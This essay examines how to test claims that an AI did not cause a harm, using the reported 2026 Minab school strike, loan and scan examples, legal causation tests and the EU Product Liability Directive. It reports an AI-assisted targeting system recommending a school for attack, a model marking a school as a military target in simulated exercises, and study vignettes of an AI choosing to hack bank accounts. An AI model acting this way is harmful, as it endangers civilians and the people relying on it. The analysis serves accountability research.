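# What evidence could show that an AI system did not cause a harmful outcome

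## What the claim "the AI did not cause it" can mean

Organisations use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, and armed forces use it to help choose targets. In many of these settings, the software produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person then decides. When such a decision does harm, the company that made the software or the organisation that used it often says that the AI was not the cause. This claim matters in court, where an injured person can usually recover damages only from someone whose conduct or product caused the injury. It also matters to investigators who want to know what to repair.

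Nobody can check the claim "the AI did not cause it" by direct observation, because it depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Suppose a bank officer refuses a loan after the bank's software gives the applicant a low score. Whether the score caused the refusal depends on what the officer would have done without it, but the officer never decided the case without the score. Any evidence must therefore be indirect, and how good it is depends on exactly what the person making the claim is denying.

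### The pipeline and four denials

A pipeline is the chain of software and human steps that ends in one decision about a person or event. In its simplest form it looks like this:

```
someone selects the case
   → the AI produces an output
      → the software shows the output to the reviewer
         → the reviewer decides
            → staff carry out the decision
               → harm
```

The reviewer is the person who makes or approves the final decision. In real pipelines, AI can also act at the start, for instance when a program sorts job applications and so determines which ones a recruiter opens. The chain can also break at any link. For example, the software may produce a score that nobody opens, or an officer may open it only after writing the refusal.

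Someone who says that the AI did not cause a harm may mean any of four things:

1. Nobody used the AI in this case.
2. People used the AI, but it made no difference to the outcome.
3. The AI made a difference, but it worked properly.
4. The AI contributed, but a person bears the responsibility.

The claim that the AI was not used is the simplest of these and in principle the easiest to test, because it concerns whether specific events happened. But it has to be true of every step in the process. A recruiter who never saw a score can truthfully deny having used one, even if a sorting program had already removed the applicant or the applicant's rivals. The claim also has to name the software, because a process may include AI components from several companies, and one company can be right about its own product when another company's product caused the harm.

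Someone who claims that the AI made no difference accepts that the output existed, and perhaps that the reviewer read it, but denies that the outcome would have changed without it. Testing this claim requires a baseline to imagine in the AI's place, such as an older program, a colleague's opinion, more time with the file, or nothing at all. Different baselines can give different answers for the same case. The claim is even harder to assess when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that two factors would each have been enough to produce it.

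A company that says its product worked properly is making a claim about performance, not causation. A calculator that multiplies correctly still helps to cause a wrong invoice if a clerk types in the wrong price. Test results and specifications can help show whether the product worked properly, but they don't show what would have happened without it. Similarly, the claim that a person bears the responsibility is about blame or legal liability, not causation. Every pipeline with a reviewer has a human decision near its end, so pointing to that decision doesn't show whether the AI swayed the reviewer.

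Only non-use and no difference are claims that the AI did not cause the outcome. The other two may be good defences, but someone who makes them either concedes that the AI was a cause or doesn't address the question. Speakers easily shift between the four claims because "the AI did not cause it" can express any of them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

People made all four claims, or close versions of them, after a missile strike in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry by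 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The public knows about that inquiry only from officials who talked to reporters.

American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and drafts courses of action for the units that will strike. It can also suggest targets. Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was used within Maven, but accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scanned and summarised documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on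 the first day.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) retells the account that officials gave to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had set it apart years before the war, and some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that analysts had recorded the changes in 2019 in a system with no link to that database. According to EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg report, Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed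 the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes.

In March it was still an open question whether anyone had used AI on this target at all. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon about this in a letter of 12 March, which Air Force Times quoted. Citing the pending investigation, Central Command had already declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about the strike and any role for AI. Its refusal to comment doesn't show whether AI was used.

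Six days after the letter, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. They said analysts had built the target list over decades and the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Much of this was inference from usual practice, such as the claim that the compound "would have been" a target that planners had chosen in advance. The officials who spoke in September described the same stale record but said a Maven recommendation followed it. The stale record does not rule out the software as a cause, because a harm can have several but-for causes, meaning things without which it would not have happened. Both an outdated database entry and a system that passed the entry on to hurried staff could be among them.

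Albergotti's report also contains the best available argument that Maven made no difference. Reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target, so on this argument they would have approved it whatever software they used. But that depends on what Maven is compared with. According to the Bloomberg report, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If the same staff had used the same database with slower tools, someone might have used the extra hours to compare the photographs or search the internet, where the school was easy to find. The published accounts do not show whether anyone would have. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* made a weaker claim about the language model alone, that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, though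 a role that was not decisive could still have changed the outcome.

The stale database record also creates a problem called confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two occur together whether or not one causes the other. The record would lead Maven to recommend the site and a reviewer to approve it. Because the recommendation and the approval would match even if the reviewer had ignored Maven, the match alone cannot show that the reviewer followed the software.

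Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. Former officials told O'Connor that, in the war as a whole, the AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Both statements are about what the software was supposed to do, and both could be true even if Maven was a cause. 凤凰网 also reported that some Central Command staff had expected the platform to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If they skipped a check because no warning appeared, the software influenced the decision by not giving one.

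Two prominent people pointed to human control of the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting and that he believed a person had made the final call. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the use had not violated the company's policies because a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*), which is not a denial of any kind.

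Pentagon investigators counted reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the factors in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). A software company could answer such a finding by saying there is no evidence its product was at fault. "At fault" could mean that the software malfunctioned or that it helped cause the harm. Even if the company means the second, it is claiming only a lack of evidence, and how strongly this supports the company depends on who looked for evidence and how.

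### No evidence of influence, and evidence of no influence

A bank that keeps no record of what its officers see on their screens will find no sign that an AI's score influenced a refusal, even if the score decided every refusal. The detection rate is the probability that a search would find signs of the AI's influence if there was any. Finding no signs is evidence against influence only if this rate is high.

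Suppose that the score influenced exactly half of 200 loan refusals. An investigator searches every file with a method that detects influence 90% of the time and never reports it where there was none. The search finds nothing in 10 of the 100 influenced refusals and nothing in the 100 others. For any one refusal, finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of influence from 50% to about 9% (10 of 110). With a detection rate of 30%, the investigator could do the same work and truthfully report the same result, but finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 41% (70 of 170).

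In general, if p is the probability of influence before the search and d is the detection rate, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The starting probability matters as much as the search:

| Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no real search) | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

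Courts use two rules to turn such probabilities into verdicts. One is the standard of proof, which sets how probable a claim must be to count as proved. In most civil cases, it must be more likely than not. Starting from even odds, a weak search that finds nothing is enough to make "no influence" more likely than influence, which is a reason to be wary of assuming even odds. If other evidence puts the probability of influence at 80%, a search that finds nothing needs a detection rate above 75% to bring that probability below 50%.

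The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays unsettled. If nobody can quantify the detection rate, for example, an injured person will probably lose if they have to prove the AI's influence, but will probably win on the same evidence if the defendant has to disprove it. Which side carries the burden depends on the legal system and the type of claim.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which occur in real searches and make an empty result slightly less reassuring. If the method wrongly reports influence in 10% of clean cases, the two figures from even odds rise from 9% to 10% and from 41% to 44%. The calculation also leaves out repeated searches, which help only if the new search can catch what the old one missed. Two independent searches that each detect influence 30% of the time will together detect it 51% of the time, but two experts who read the same incomplete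 log may together detect it no more than 30% of the time.

The detection rate also depends on how the AI influenced the decision. Searching reviewing officers' notes for mentions of the score might catch an officer who relied on it openly, but would miss one who hurried because the software made the work look finished. To measure the rate rather than guess it, an investigator has to test the method on cases in which the AI is already known to have swayed the decision and count how many it detects.

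By this measure, the public denials about Minab carry little weight so far. A chief executive who does not know what role a model played cannot cite a lack of signs as evidence that it played none. An announcement by Palantir that it had found no sign of influence would carry considerable weight if the company had examined Maven's records for that target and how staff used them, but almost none if it had only checked that the program ran without errors.

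Evidence from outside the case is also limited in showing that an AI system did cause the harm. In November the evaluation company Vals tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, in simulated targeting exercises, and the model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result makes it more believable that a language model could err in this way, but it cannot show whether anyone at Central Command relied on Claude's output in February. The Pentagon's investigators are better placed to find that out because they can question the staff involved.

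## Tests of causation when a person and a machine both contribute

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when removing a cause removes the harm. When a person's and an AI's answers both support the same decision, the test's result depends on how the pipeline combines those answers.

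### One loan refusal in three pipelines

Suppose a bank refuses a loan after its AI has rejected the application. The human reviewer also opposes the loan, and would have done so whatever the AI's answer.

In a joint pipeline, the bank refuses only if both say no:

| AI | Reviewer | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | refused |
| no | yes | granted |
| yes | no | granted |
| yes | yes | granted |

The top row is what happened. If either had said yes, the bank would have granted the loan, so both answers are but-for causes.

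In a veto pipeline, one no is enough:

| AI | Reviewer | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | refused |
| no | yes | refused |
| yes | no | refused |
| yes | yes | granted |

Here the refusal is overdetermined, because the application would have been refused if either the AI or the reviewer alone had rejected it. Neither rejection is therefore a but-for cause, and a court that used only the but-for test would have to conclude that neither decision caused the refusal.

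Courts faced this problem long before computers. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) describes American cases in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either might have destroyed alone. In a 1902 Massachusetts case, two noisy motorcycles passed on either side of a wagon and frightened the horse. Each rider could have argued that the horse would have bolted without him, but the court held that both had contributed.

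In a screening pipeline, the AI rejects weak applications by itself, and the reviewer sees only the rest:

| AI | Reviewer | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| no | never sees the file | refused |
| yes | no | refused |
| yes | yes | granted |

This time the reviewer never opened the file but would have refused the application. The AI's refusal is not a but-for cause, because the application would have been refused anyway, even though the AI alone made the decision. Philosophers call this preemption, where one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. A small design change removes the problem by having the AI flag doubtful applications for the reviewer while the bank grants the rest automatically. A refusal then requires both the AI's flag and the reviewer's refusal, so both are but-for causes.

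The reviewer's independence also matters. If a reviewer in the veto pipeline said no only because the AI did, the reviewer would have said yes without the AI's no, so the AI's no would be a but-for cause.

Wright concludes that the but-for test is good at identifying causes but unreliable for ruling them out. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted an influential statement of American product liability law, would still apply the test to faulty product designs, so a design would not count as a cause if something else would have caused the injury anyway. Wright objects that this contradicts court decisions on merged fires, pollution from several sources and multiple exposures to asbestos.

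### The NESS test

Wright's alternative is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which builds on work that H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. Under this test, something contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

In the veto pipeline, three conditions were together enough for a refusal: the applicant applied, the bank's rule was to refuse after a single no, and the AI's answer was no. The first two are not enough without the third, so the AI's no is a cause. The same reasoning holds with the reviewer's no in its place, so the reviewer's no is also a cause. In the joint pipeline, every sufficient set must include both answers, so the result is the same as under the but-for test. In the screening pipeline, the reviewer never said no, so only the AI's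 no can belong to a sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred.

The test also covers contributions too small to cause the harm alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case decided in 1904, 26 mill owners each released a small amount of waste into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single mill's waste was necessary for the damage or enough to cause it. Similarly, a bank might run five fraud-detection programs and refuse anyone whom at least three of them flag. If all five flag an applicant, removing one flag would not change the refusal, and one flag alone would not lead to a refusal. But any three flags are enough, and each is necessary within its group of three, so all five contributed.

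Critics object that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would wrongly make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, a condition that was not met. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee her death, because if the poison does not kill her, she is already dead.

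Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, also think the test mishandles preemption. They warn that the obvious fix, requiring the set to be *causally* sufficient, risks circularity because the test is supposed to explain what causing is. In the screening pipeline, for example, a weak application and a strict reviewer might look like a sufficient set. Wright would exclude that set because every step of the causal process must actually have happened, and the file never reached the reviewer.

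They also object that NESS assumes a deterministic world, since no set of conditions guarantees an outcome that depends partly on chance. An analyst can usually still apply NESS to an AI that chooses its words partly at random, by treating the random numbers that the program drew as one more condition in the set.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects general accounts of causation like NESS. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too much on personal intuition. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it, though Wright is its leading advocate.

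### Substantial factor and material contribution

Many American courts have asked instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Jeremiah Smith proposed the phrase in 1911 and 1912, and the American Law Institute adopted it in its Restatements, summaries of the law that many courts rely on. Under the Second Restatement of 1965, negligence is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. But if two forces are "actively operating" and each is sufficient by itself to cause the harm, a jury may find that the negligent one was a substantial factor.

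In the veto pipeline, this exception would let a jury find that a negligently built AI was a substantial factor in the harm. Read literally, the exception does not apply to the screening pipeline, because the reviewer never acted and so there were not two active forces. The AI's maker would then avoid liability.

Wright criticises both this gap and the restriction to active forces. Suppose a chain can hold 200 pounds, but Bob lets a link rust and it now holds only 150. Carol hangs 220 pounds on it, and it breaks at the rusty link. Either the rust or the extra weight was enough to break it, but rust is not an active force, so under the Restatement's wording neither is a substantial factor. A safety check missing from a bank's software is not an active force either, so the same problem could arise there.

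A more basic complaint is that the word "substantial" mixes a factual question, whether something contributed, with a judgement about who should pay. The legal scholar Dan Dobbs called the test "not so much a test as an incantation". William Prosser, who led work on the Second Restatement, thought courts could use the phrase for the factual question alone. David Fischer, another legal scholar, valued the mixture in hard cases where several people failed to act. The mixture could also help the maker of one of the five fraud-detection programs, who could argue that one flag in five is not substantial. That argument would fail under NESS.

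Under the related idea of material contribution, conduct counts as a cause if it added to the harm in more than a trivial way. In *Anderson*, one of the merged-fire cases, the plaintiff had to prove only that the railway's fire was "a material or substantial factor", not that it could have destroyed the property alone. Material contribution fits harms that build up, such as pollution, better than it fits a loan refusal, because there is no obvious way to measure the AI's share of a single refusal.

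### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, tried to remove such ambiguity by defining causation within a mathematical model. The model consists of variables and equations that describe how they depend on one another. For the veto pipeline, let A = 1 if the AI says no, R = 1 if the reviewer says no, and L = 1 if the bank refuses the loan. The rule that one no is enough becomes

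L = max(A, R).

In the actual case, all three variables equal 1. The AI's no is an actual cause of the refusal if it meets three conditions:

1. The AI said no, and the bank refused the loan.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables, under which changing the AI's answer changes the outcome. If the AI still says no under that contingency, the bank must still refuse, even if some of the other variables return to their actual values.
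3. The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary. (Without this condition, "the AI said no and the reviewer sneezed" could count as a cause.)

The first condition holds. For the second, suppose the reviewer had said yes (R = 0). The bank would then refuse the loan if the AI said no and grant it if the AI said yes. If the AI says no, the bank also refuses when R is set back to 1. The third condition holds because the proposed cause is a single event. The AI's no is therefore a cause, and so is the reviewer's no by the same argument. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), early versions of the definition appear at first glance to combine necessity and sufficiency, the two ingredients of NESS.

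The definition has changed because of counterexamples. In one, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the original 2001 definition, loading B's gun was a cause of the death, and a 2005 update fixed this. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a stricter version, under which the other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. In the veto pipeline, the reviewer said no, and with that held fixed, changing the AI's answer does not change the outcome. Under this version, the cause is the two answers together, and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern notes that such parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes, so a company could not fairly use this version to say that its AI played no causal role. All three versions are still used, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026)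 applies them to diagrams that engineers use to trace failures.

The screening pipeline needs an extra variable for whether the reviewer actually refused the application. Without it, the equation is the same as in the veto pipeline, because R records only the reviewer's opinion, and a reviewer who never saw the file wrongly counts as a cause. In fact, the reviewer did not refuse the application. If that is held fixed and the AI's answer changes to yes, the bank grants the loan, so the AI's no is a cause. Changing the reviewer's opinion makes no difference. Halpern concludes from such cases that people show which of two potential causes was the real one by looking for a fact that would have been different if the other had been the cause, such as the side from which a bullet entered. In the screening pipeline, that fact is whether the file reached the reviewer.

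The main objection is that the result depends on the model, and the definition does not determine which model is right. Halpern considers this an advantage because the two sides can argue openly about which model fits the facts. Fischer (*Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, 2024) cautions that the approach is viable only if someone can provide suitable models of legal cases. Adding a small detail to a model can change the result. If the model of the veto pipeline distinguishes refusals by the AI alone, by the reviewer alone and by both, the AI's refusal becomes a full cause even under the 2015 version of the definition.

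Halpern has also worked on a refinement that excludes far-fetched contingencies. He concedes that a modeller could use it to reject any causal claim by calling the necessary contingency abnormal, but argues that legal standards and research on how people judge causes limit what counts as normal.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to the definition. Something that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of

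1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to change before any one of the remaining six is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

In the joint pipeline, the outcome already depends on each answer, so the AI and the reviewer both have a degree of 1. In the veto pipeline, one answer has to change before the other matters, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the screening pipeline, the reviewer has a degree of 0. The AI's degree is 1 if the model allows a contingency in which the reviewer receives the file and opposes the loan but does not refuse it, and 1/2 if the model excludes this contingency as unrealistic.

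A court could not use these numbers directly to divide damages, because they add up to 2 in the joint pipeline and so are not shares of the harm. They also fall as redundancy rises. If a bank had five programs that could each refuse a loan alone, and all five did so, each would have a degree of 1/5. The bank could lower each supplier's degree by adding more such programs, without making a wrongful refusal any less likely.

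Halpern admits that the measure is naive and suggests variants, such as giving more weight to voters who control more votes. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral responsibility. They propose a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible. In one example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The person holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

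### If the reviewer would have refused anyway

The tests give the following results for the AI's no when the reviewer would have refused anyway:

| Test | Joint pipeline | Veto pipeline | Screening pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Substantial factor (Second Restatement) | jury may find it | jury may find it | excluded if read literally |
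| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | cause | part of a cause | cause |

In the veto and screening pipelines, proof that the reviewer would have refused anyway therefore defeats a but-for claim but not a claim under NESS or the Halpern-Pearl definition. In the joint pipeline, it does not defeat even the but-for claim, because the reviewer's no was not enough by itself. An estimate of the probability of necessity has the same limit as the but-for test, because that is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the AI.

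To defeat a claim under the broader tests, a defendant has to show that the AI's output played no part in the decision. This is harder when the AI only advises and a reviewer makes the decision, which is also an issue in the dispute over the insurer UnitedHealth's denials of care. Suppose a reviewer reads a low score from the AI, notices a large unpaid debt that would have been enough for a refusal, and refuses the loan. The score is a cause under NESS if the reviewer acted on both, but not if the reviewer ignored it. Showing that the reviewer refuses everyone with such a debt does not establish whether the score also played a part.

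Even proof that the AI contributed to the harm would not settle who has to pay for it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility.

### The choice of baseline

The result under any of these tests also depends on the baseline. Suppose that an applicant asks for $20,000, the AI confuses the applicant with someone who has defaulted on a loan, and the reviewer follows its advice to refuse. Three baselines could give three different results:

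| Baseline | What the bank would have done | Loan lost because of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: the reviewer reads the file unaided | lent $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The AI, working correctly | lent $12,000 on its advice | $12,000 |
| The earlier procedure: a scorecard that rejects anyone new to their job | refused | none |

Wright argues that the right comparison depends on what the defendant did wrong. If a driver was speeding, the question is whether the excess speed contributed to the crash, not whether driving did. By this reasoning, someone who alleges a software defect should compare the actual AI with one that worked correctly. If the wrong was using AI at all, they should compare what happened with what would have happened if the bank had acted lawfully, which might have meant using the earlier procedure or an unaided review.

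Some scholars, including Robert Keeton and Leon Green, preferred to ask whether the defendant's conduct as a whole was a cause and to limit liability at a later stage. Wright says that this makes the causal question almost trivial and can lead to absurd results, and that few courts have favoured it. For the bank, it would mean asking only whether using the AI contributed to the refusal, regardless of any fault in the software.

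Causation can also depend on which alternatives were open to each party. Halpern describes a case where one defendant released 15 units of effluent, another released 13, and 14 were enough to cause injury. The first defendant's discharge is a but-for cause. If that defendant could only have released everything or nothing, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition. But if the first could have released 4 units, the injury would then have depended on the second's 13, so they count as a cause. Similarly, whether a reviewer's doubts helped cause a refusal could depend on whether the bank could have adjusted the weight of the AI's score or only switched the AI off.

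### How lay people divide causation between an AI and a human

Jurors have to apply these tests, and the legal wording can confuse them. Wright cites a study in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed thought the traditional legal term "proximate cause" meant something like an approximate or estimated cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people divide causation between a human and an AI when both contribute.

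The research consisted of five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the harm. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party. The stories stated the facts as certain and did not include a case like the veto pipeline, and participants did not deliberate as a jury would.

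In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen hacking on its own. On average, they rated the AI's causality at 80 and the user's at 42. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided:

| Version of the story | AI's causality | User's causality |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 |
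| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the harm would have been about as unlikely without the AI (22) as without the user (24). They still rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause of the harm, so they were not simply applying the but-for test.

The third study swapped the roles. When a person hacked the accounts on an AI's orders, participants rated the person's causality at about 84 and the AI's at about 56. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose hacking, they rated the person above 90 and the AI below 30. These versions are the closest to a loan pipeline in which the reviewer acts last, and their results suggest that jurors may be receptive to a software company's argument that the human decision caused the harm.

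The fourth study added the developer, which gave participants another human to hold responsible. They rated the developer's causality at 78 when it had ignored the results of security tests and at 82 when it had not run the tests. In the version without tests, where the AI chose the hacking, the user's ratings fell significantly, while the AI's barely changed.

The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, the user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 for the same version in the second study, although the user did the same thing in both. A lawyer who describes a bank's software to a jury as several programs might therefore lead jurors to assign a smaller share of causation to the people who used it.

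## What a defendant must prove when the burden is reversed

An injured person normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Under a reversed burden, the court presumes causation and the defendant has to disprove it. Legislators and judges have shifted the burden, wholly or in part, for defective products, discrimination and accidents with several possible culprits. The rules differ in what the defendant must prove.

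### Doubt, disproof and another explanation

Suppose a hospital's AI marks a chest scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. The patient sues the company that made the AI, and the court presumes that the AI's error caused the delay.

The law might require the company only to cast doubt on causation, for example by showing that this radiologist often misses such tumours when working unaided. If that leaves the court undecided, the company wins. American federal courts treat most presumptions in civil cases this way. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the defendant has to produce evidence against the presumed fact, but the plaintiff still has to persuade the court.

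A stricter law would require the defendant to show that the AI more likely than not made no difference. If the court were undecided, the patient would win. The radiologist's general record would probably not be enough, unless it showed that the radiologist missed most tumours of this kind. Records showing that the radiologist never opened the AI's result would be much better evidence.

The law might also require the company to show what else caused the harm. This is a different task from disproving the AI's involvement, and it can be harder. If the AI was offline when a radiologist missed a tumour, the company can disprove the AI's involvement without knowing why the radiologist missed it. Proving another cause rules out the AI only if the two could not have worked together. For example, the company might prove that the radiologist was exhausted and careless, but this would not show that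 the AI made no difference, because an exhausted radiologist may be more likely to trust the AI.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but an update or an AI's continued learning can change a product so much that it counts as new.

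Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive then eases that burden in several steps.

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Under Article 9, the court must then order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical material in an easily understood form. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The company can also request evidence from the patient.

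These rules cover only what the two sides hold. In the scan case, the hospital probably has the records of what the radiologist saw and did. If the patient has not sued the hospital, access to those records depends on national law.

If the company does not hand over the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, but not that the defect caused the harm. Withholding evidence therefore does not by itself lose the company the case.

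The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The court presumes a defect too if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use, such as a glass bottle exploding, caused the damage. An AI that misses one tumour has not obviously malfunctioned, since even a good one will miss some.

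Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. Judges are to decide this mainly from similar cases. For example, if the AI has a known flaw that makes it miss small tumours, harm from an untreated small tumour would be typically consistent with the defect. The text is unclear on whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as "established". If it does, a company that refuses disclosure could face a presumption that its product was defective and then a presumption that the defect caused the damage.

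In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the 1985 directive to the case of a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. It let national judges infer causation from circumstantial evidence but barred them from treating a fixed list of facts as always sufficient. By contrast, judges must presume causation under the new directive when the conditions are met, though the company can still rebut the presumption.

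If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove the defect or the causal link, even after full disclosure, the patient has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. One example in the recitals is a link that the patient could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove that they are.

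How much this helps depends on the country. According to the recitals, national courts often require a high degree of probability, and a patient who can show only a 60% chance of causation would lose under that standard. The change may be small in Ireland, where civil courts already ask what is more likely than not, because "likely" could mean much the same thing.

### What it takes to rebut the presumption

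Article 10 gives the defendant the right to rebut each of these presumptions but sets no standard for doing so. By contrast, Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving it "probable" that the defect arose after the product reached the market. This defence is unavailable for software still under the manufacturer's control.

Article 10 is more plausibly read as requiring the company to disprove causation than merely to cast doubt on it. If doubt were enough, the route for claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving their case would be almost useless. A patient who has shown a 60% probability of causation has left 40% doubt, so the presumption would fail as soon as it arose. German civil procedure, for example, normally requires a party that faces a statutory presumption to convince the court of the opposite. The recitals might suggest that doubt is enough, because they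 say that the aim is to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Article 10 does not require the company to show what else caused the harm.

The difference between these standards is large when the company's evidence is a search that found no sign of the AI's influence. The formula for empty searches gives the detection rate that the company would need. The right-hand column uses 10% to represent a court that has to be almost sure the AI made no difference:

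| Probability of causation before the search | Detection rate needed to lower it to 50% | Detection rate needed to lower it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 89% |
| 60% | 33% | 93% |
| 80% | 75% | 97% |

A mediocre search could therefore be enough in one country and nearly worthless in another.

Because the patient alleges a defect, the baseline is the same AI working correctly, not the absence of AI. Suppose the radiologist wrote "no tumour" before opening the AI's result. This shows that the radiologist would have missed the tumour unaided, but the defect may still have contributed to the harm, because a correct warning might have prompted a second look. The company would have a stronger defence if it showed that a version without the defect would also have marked this scan as clear, or that the radiologist never looked at the AI's result.

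If either the AI's warning or the radiologist's own suspicion would have led to treatment, this is a joint pipeline, and the radiologist's error does not clear the company. But if the radiologist would have ignored the warning, the but-for test favours the company, while broader tests might not. The directive does not define causation, so which test applies will largely depend on national law.

### Third parties and the harms left out

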